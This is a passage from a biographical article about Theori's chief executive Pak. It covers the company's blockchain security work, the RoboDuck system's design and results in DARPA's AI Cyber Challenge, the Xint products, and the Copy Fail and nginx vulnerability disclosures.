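Pak said that he looks for problem-solving ability more than for contest results or years of experience. He gave the analogy of a student who repeats the same mathematics workbook until every problem in it is easy, but who may still be lost when a new kind of problem comes up. So Theori's interviewers give candidates something unexpected, in conversation or in a practical exercise, and watch whether they give up, look for a clue or try an unusual approach.

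Pak agrees with the common complaint that people who are good at contests are not always good at work, and says the reverse is also true. Still, most of Kaprica's staff came from the CTF team PPP, and Theori's benefits include support for employees who enter CTFs and a period each year for independent research.

### ChainLight

Theori launched ChainLight, its blockchain security service, in September 2022. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that can hold and move money. A running contract is often hard to change, and anyone can send it instructions, so a vulnerability can let a thief empty it in minutes. ChainLight reviewed contracts for flaws before they went into use and monitored activity on blockchains afterwards. In September 2023 it added a risk management platform called DART.

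Pak was ChainLight's chief executive, and the Blockworks biography describes him as its co-founder. He wrote an opinion article for the site under that title, probably in late 2023 or the first half of 2024, since the biography includes the 2023 DEF CON win but not the one in August 2024. *It's time for blockchain security firms to join forces* argued that security firms should agree on common standards and tell the affected project about a vulnerability before telling the public. Pak warned that disclosures often accidentally tip off criminals as well.

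Theori's experience with Edge shows that the rule is not enough by itself to protect users. Microsoft had learned of the flaws and fixed them before Theori published its code, but criminals still used the code against people who had not updated.

ChainLight seems to be a division of Theori rather than a separate company. Web3Connect's directory entry, *ChainLight*, describes it as Theori's "Web3 security division" (Web3 is a common name for services built on blockchains) and gives its founding year as 2016, which is Theori's. The site has a 2026 copyright notice, but directories can keep listing a business long after it has become inactive, so the entry is weak evidence that ChainLight is still active. Theori's timeline has no ChainLight entry after DART, and Pak's Dreamhack profile doesn't list ChainLight among his current positions. He may have handed it over, or he may count it as part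 of running Theori.

### Honours and advisory posts

The South Korean government awarded three honours in successive years. The first was a cybersecurity award from the foreign ministry in July 2022. A year later the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, presented a plaque of appreciation for security education, which is Dreamhack's field. The third was a presidential commendation in April 2024 for contributions to information and communications technology.

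Pak's profile lists all three awards as his own, and Theori's timeline lists them as company milestones. Pak could have received the commendation and the plaque personally for the company's work, which would make both lists fair.

Pak also sits on the Cybersecurity Innovation Committee of SK Group, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates, whose businesses include the mobile operator SK Telecom. His profile lists this post and a seat on the board of an organisation called Project Plasma as current, but gives no start dates.

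## AI systems and the chief executive's role, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest for cyber reasoning systems, which find vulnerabilities, prove they are real and patch them without human help. DARPA's earlier contest, which Mayhem won in 2016, used small programs written for the occasion. AIxCC instead used open-source software that hospitals, banks and utilities rely on. The organisers planted new flaws in this software and let the competing systems use large language models.

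According to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), the company skipped AIxCC's funded track because it lacked the information to write a proposal it believed in. It applied to the open track at the end of April 2024, just before entries closed, and had a system ready by August. Theori named the system RoboDuck, after its CTF team, The Duck.

### How RoboDuck works

When it released RoboDuck's code, Theori (2025) explained how the system looks for mistakes such as copying a user's name from a file into a 64-character space without checking the length. A longer name would overwrite neighbouring memory.

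RoboDuck first collects possible bugs. Infer, a conventional analysis tool, reports operations that it can't prove safe, and about 99.9% of its reports were false alarms by Theori's criteria. Language models also read the code, either one function at a time or several related files together. A model given only a function that copies data might flag it, but with the related files it could find that another function has already checked the data's length. When the task concerns only a recent change to the code, two AI agents (language models that can use tools, for example to search files) study that change, which produces far fewer false alarms. A fuzzer runs alongside these methods.

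This can leave tens of thousands of reports, too many to investigate closely. So a language model first judges whether each one is "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and RoboDuck turns the probabilities behind that answer into a score, for about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent then investigates at most the top 20%, for about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports, scoring costs about $10 and the agent up to $1,000, compared with about $5,000 if the agent investigated every report.

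For each bug that survives, RoboDuck tries to prove it by finding an input that makes the program fail. One agent writes a short script that puts chosen values, such as a name, into a file of the right format. Other agents, running on three different language models at once, look for values that trigger the bug. In the example, a name of several hundred characters might trigger it. RoboDuck runs each attempt, checks for a crash, and stops the other agents once one succeeds.

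To save time, another agent starts writing a patch while the search for a proof continues. When a proof arrives, RoboDuck runs it on the patched program. If the program still crashes, the agent tries again.

### Language models and fuzzing

Theori called this design "LLM-first", meaning that language models did the main work, with fuzzing and conventional analysis as backup. Its engineers expected the system to improve as the models did, without extra work, and found this the most interesting way to build such a system.

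Other finalists relied more on fuzzing. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the contest using the teams' code and the organisers' records, and found that two of the seven finalists, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, used only fuzzing for their proofs. 42-b3yond-6ug used language models only for supporting tasks, such as writing the fuzzer's starting inputs. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined as many techniques as it could.

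Zhang and colleagues describe five finalists, including Theori, that used language models to craft proofs directly, so Theori appears to have been wrong when it wrote that no other team had done so. But Zhang and colleagues did judge RoboDuck's design the "most agentic" of the seven finalists.

The approach seems to have helped most with Java, where Theori had the best score of any finalist for proving flaws. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's planted flaws, it found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow complex formats.

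### Results and disputed figures

In the August 2024 semifinal, each system had four hours per project and $100 to spend on language models. Theori estimated that feeding the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, through the cheapest available model once would have cost about $130.

Theori says that RoboDuck came first, with the most "achievements" and the most kinds of bugs found. DARPA (2024) lists the seven qualifiers alphabetically, without ranks, so the first-place claim relies on Theori's account. Each qualifier received $2 million, regardless of rank.

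Theori (2025) put the semifinal field at "over 100 teams" in a press release, and CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives 90. But DARPA received nearly 40 systems, and Zhang and colleagues count 42 teams. The larger numbers may include teams that registered but never submitted a system. RoboDuck competed against at most about 40 other systems.

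In the final, which ended in August 2025, the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human intervention. A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6, with less for slower work, and inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. Theori finished third and won $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues give these figures for the top three:

| Team | Final score | Points lost for inaccuracy | Share of patches that were correct |
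|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 31.7% |

Without the penalties, Theori would have come second, with 227 points to Trail of Bits' 220. RoboDuck's bad patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because it generated patches in parallel and didn't remove duplicates well enough. It also submitted a limited number of patches for flaws it had not proved.

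RoboDuck also stopped working partway through. The organisers' records show no activity from it after the fourth of seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third. A year earlier, Theori had warned that a system's skill at finding bugs doesn't matter if the system crashes.

The press release also says that RoboDuck found "34 vulnerabilities in real-world software", but many of these had been planted for the competition. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real ones. Even if RoboDuck had found all 25, at least nine of its 34 would have been planted, and the actual number of planted flaws is probably much higher.

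The total of 34 is plausible, though. Theori earned 54.3 points for proofs, which were worth at most 2 points each, so the judges must have accepted at least 28.

### Who built it

Theori assigned two experienced employees to the project in 2024 but does not name them in its accounts of RoboDuck. Its team also included people who had worked on Mayhem. Pak was chief executive when Theori entered the competition and spoke for the company afterwards, but none of these accounts credits him with designing the system or writing its code.

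In the press release, Pak said the work addressed "complex flaws that were previously impossible to solve at scale". This was true of some of the flaws. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the ordinary fuzzer found just over half of the planted flaws, and the finalists found another 22 that it had missed.

### From RoboDuck to Xint

Finalists had to publish their systems' code to collect their prizes, so anyone can download RoboDuck, but running it is harder because it was built for a cluster of rented computers and a large budget. Representatives of the top three teams told CyberScoop that they would put most of the prize money into more research or look for ways to sell the technology.

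Theori's commercial product line is Xint. Xint Code reads source code, as RoboDuck does, while Xint Web attacks a running website without seeing its code. Pak told Dreamhack that Xint can find mistakes in business logic and attacks that take several steps. An online shop has a business logic mistake if it lets a customer use the same discount code twice, even if nothing crashes.

In July 2026 Theori launched Xint Pulse, an on-demand AI penetration testing service, as Bang (방, 2026) reported in *티오리, 온디멘드 AI 모의해킹 솔루션 ‘진트 펄스’ 선보여* for ZDNet Korea. Theori had been planning such a service since at least 2022.

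The company also announced that Xint Code had found a serious vulnerability in macOS and that Apple had fixed it (Bang [방], 2026, *티오리, 애플에 보안 결함 지적...최신 맥OS 패치 이끌어내*). Xint was already widely known for finding a flaw in Linux.

### Copy Fail

Early in 2026, Taeyang Lee, a Theori employee, chose an area of the Linux kernel and ran Xint Code on it. In about an hour, it flagged a vulnerability that had been in the kernel since 2017. Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on March 23, and the developers patched it on April 1. Theori announced it on April 29 under the name Copy Fail, with a dedicated website and a working exploit.

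The flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take complete control of it. On a university server, for example, a student, or someone with a student's stolen password, could have read or changed everyone else's files. An attacker still needed some way onto the machine, which Spencer McIntyre of the security company Rapid7 called "a large limiting factor" in CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. Even so, attackers began using the flaw within days, and the US government's cybersecurity agency added it to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack.

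Theori's critics agreed that the flaw was serious but objected to the announcement, which Theori had written with AI. Caitlin Condon, head of security research at VulnCheck, called the blog post "AI slop" that distracted from the technical facts. She said security teams had to do extra work to separate the real danger from the alarm. Other researchers complained that Theori had published an exploit without properly explaining it. Hundreds more exploits appeared within five days. Condon said most were AI-made copies that only added a banner, changed the colours or translated Theori's code into another programming language. She warned organisations to be careful about running them.

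Tim Becker, a senior researcher, replied for Theori. He said the company had used AI to save time and that its staff had checked everything for accuracy. He also said Theori stood by its technical description and was holding back further details until more people had installed the patch.

The last point is hard to reconcile with publishing the exploit. An attacker can run working code without understanding it, while a defender needs the explanation to work out which systems are at risk and why. Theori gave the kernel's developers time to fix the flaw, and CyberScoop reported that the major Linux distributions had released patches before the announcement. As with the Edge exploits in 2017, people who had not installed the fix were exposed. This exploit was published four weeks after the kernel patch, compared with eight weeks after the patch in 2017.

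### The nginx flaws

In November 2026 Xint announced vulnerabilities in nginx, web server software used by roughly a third of all websites. The most serious, CVE-2026-123007, could let an attacker run code on a server over the internet without logging in. F5, which develops nginx, rated it critical in advisory K000164058, with a score of 9.2 out of 10. The flaw dated from 2015, according to The Hacker News' *10-Year-Old NGINX HTTP/2 Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code on Servers* (2026), and F5 fixed it in versions 1.31.9 and 1.30.7.

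F5 said attackers could run code only if a standard memory protection was off or could be bypassed. Researchers at the security company Wiz bypassed the protection in tests.

*It’s NGINX’s turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) reports that a researcher pointed Xint at about 50,000 lines of nginx code and let it run unattended, and that it reported serious flaws 90 minutes later. A working exploit followed within ten minutes. RoboDuck had analysed nginx in the 2024 semifinal. This flaw was presumably already in the code then, but only newly added flaws counted under the rules.

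Sources differ on how much of the credit belongs to Xint. Its announcement page, *NGINX2Root*, claims all five flaws disclosed that day and lists the other four as CVE-2026-123634, CVE-2026-123633, CVE-2026-121810 and CVE-2026-113425. Otto credits Xint with four of the five and reports that Wiz, working with other researchers, independently found two of the same flaws. F5's advisory on the critical flaw credits Xint, Rapid7's Stephen Fewer, Wiz and Ikotas Labs.

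Pak told Otto that others had "targeted NGINX with AI pentesting [penetration testing], but none found this critical bug". The advisory makes this claim doubtful, especially since Wiz used AI models to validate its findings. Pak may have meant only earlier attempts, or only tools that search without human help.

### Pak's job in 2026

Otto described Pak as "co-founder and CEO of Xint", while the Korean press still calls him the head of Theori. Theori presents Xint as its own product line, so the two titles probably refer to the same job. He now manages more than he hacks, but he told Dreamhack that he sometimes does technical work when several customers need help at once and the company is short of people.

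In an August 2025 press release, Theori claimed more than 100 client organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the login company Okta. The company did not say in the release how many people it employed or whether it had raised money since 2022. Its two AIxCC prizes totalled $3.5 million, nearly a quarter of what it raised in its 2022 round.

A more recent customer, the South Korean bank holding company Woori Financial Group, began using Xint Web for continuous testing in August 2026, as Bang (방, 2026) reported in *티오리, 우리금융그룹에 AI 모의해킹 '진트 웹' 공급*. DARPA also chose Theori to research AI that secures applications by itself, according to Bang (방, 2026) in *티오리 모의해킹 '진트', 미 DARPA ‘애플리케이션 보안 연구' 수행*.

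Theori also depends on companies that make language models. In 2025 RoboDuck used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to search for proofs. AI companies now restrict some of their models' hacking abilities. Park (박, 2026) reported in *티오리, 앤트로픽 보안 특화 AI 프로그램 참여* that in October 2026 Theori joined an Anthropic programme that gives vetted security companies access to those abilities, and that OpenAI's cyber defence programme also lists Theori. A month earlier, Theori had joined a South Korean government project to build a domestic AI model for cybersecurity, as Kim (김, 2026) reported in *티오리, 'AI 보안 특파모' 개발 참여…'진트' 노하우 녹여낸다*. If that model works well, Theori might rely less on American suppliers.

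### Pak's views on AI

Pak set out his views on AI most fully in the undated Dreamhack interview. It mentions nine DEF CON wins, so it took place after the 2025 final, and the page was online by July 20, 2026, because a reader had finished its exercises by then. Pak does not mention Copy Fail, so he may have spoken before the end of April 2026.

Pak advised newcomers to treat AI as "a tool and teammate", not a competitor. Dreamhack's users had been asking why they should practise on hard challenges that AI can already solve. He answered that telling an AI to "do this" rarely works on a complex problem. Someone has to supply context, check the results and correct the direction, and a person who understands the problem will be better at it. He limited this claim to current AI and the next year or two, and would not guess further ahead, saying that even the next month was hard to predict.

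The discoveries of 2026 partly support Pak's view. Lee's choice of where to look in the Linux kernel was the kind of context Pak meant. With nginx, however, the researcher seems to have done little more than choose the code before the first findings. People may still need to direct the AI on harder problems, but in the nginx search they did much less than Pak's description suggests.

His point about checking has stronger support. Most of RoboDuck's patches in the 2025 final were wrong, and outside researchers found the Copy Fail announcement unhelpful even though Theori's staff had reviewed it.

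By the end of the year, Pak was talking more about attackers. A series of breaches began at South Korean financial companies in late September, and some showed traces of an AI tool called ARTEX. Theori tested the tool and called for permanent AI defences in a published report, according to Bang (방, 2026) in *"AI 방어 체계 상시 구축 해야"...티오리, '아르텍스’ 심층 분석 백서 발간*. At an event in Seoul on December 2, Pak said that AI had made attacks so cheap that every organisation was now a target, according to Park (박, 2026) in *박세준 티오리 대표 "AI 공격 비용 하락, 이젠 모두가 표적"*. The breaches partly support his warning, but he also sells the kind of continuous testing it recommends.

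Pak added that the Korean security model was learning by solving hacking problems. Theori has many such problems on Dreamhack, but it is not clear whether the project uses them.
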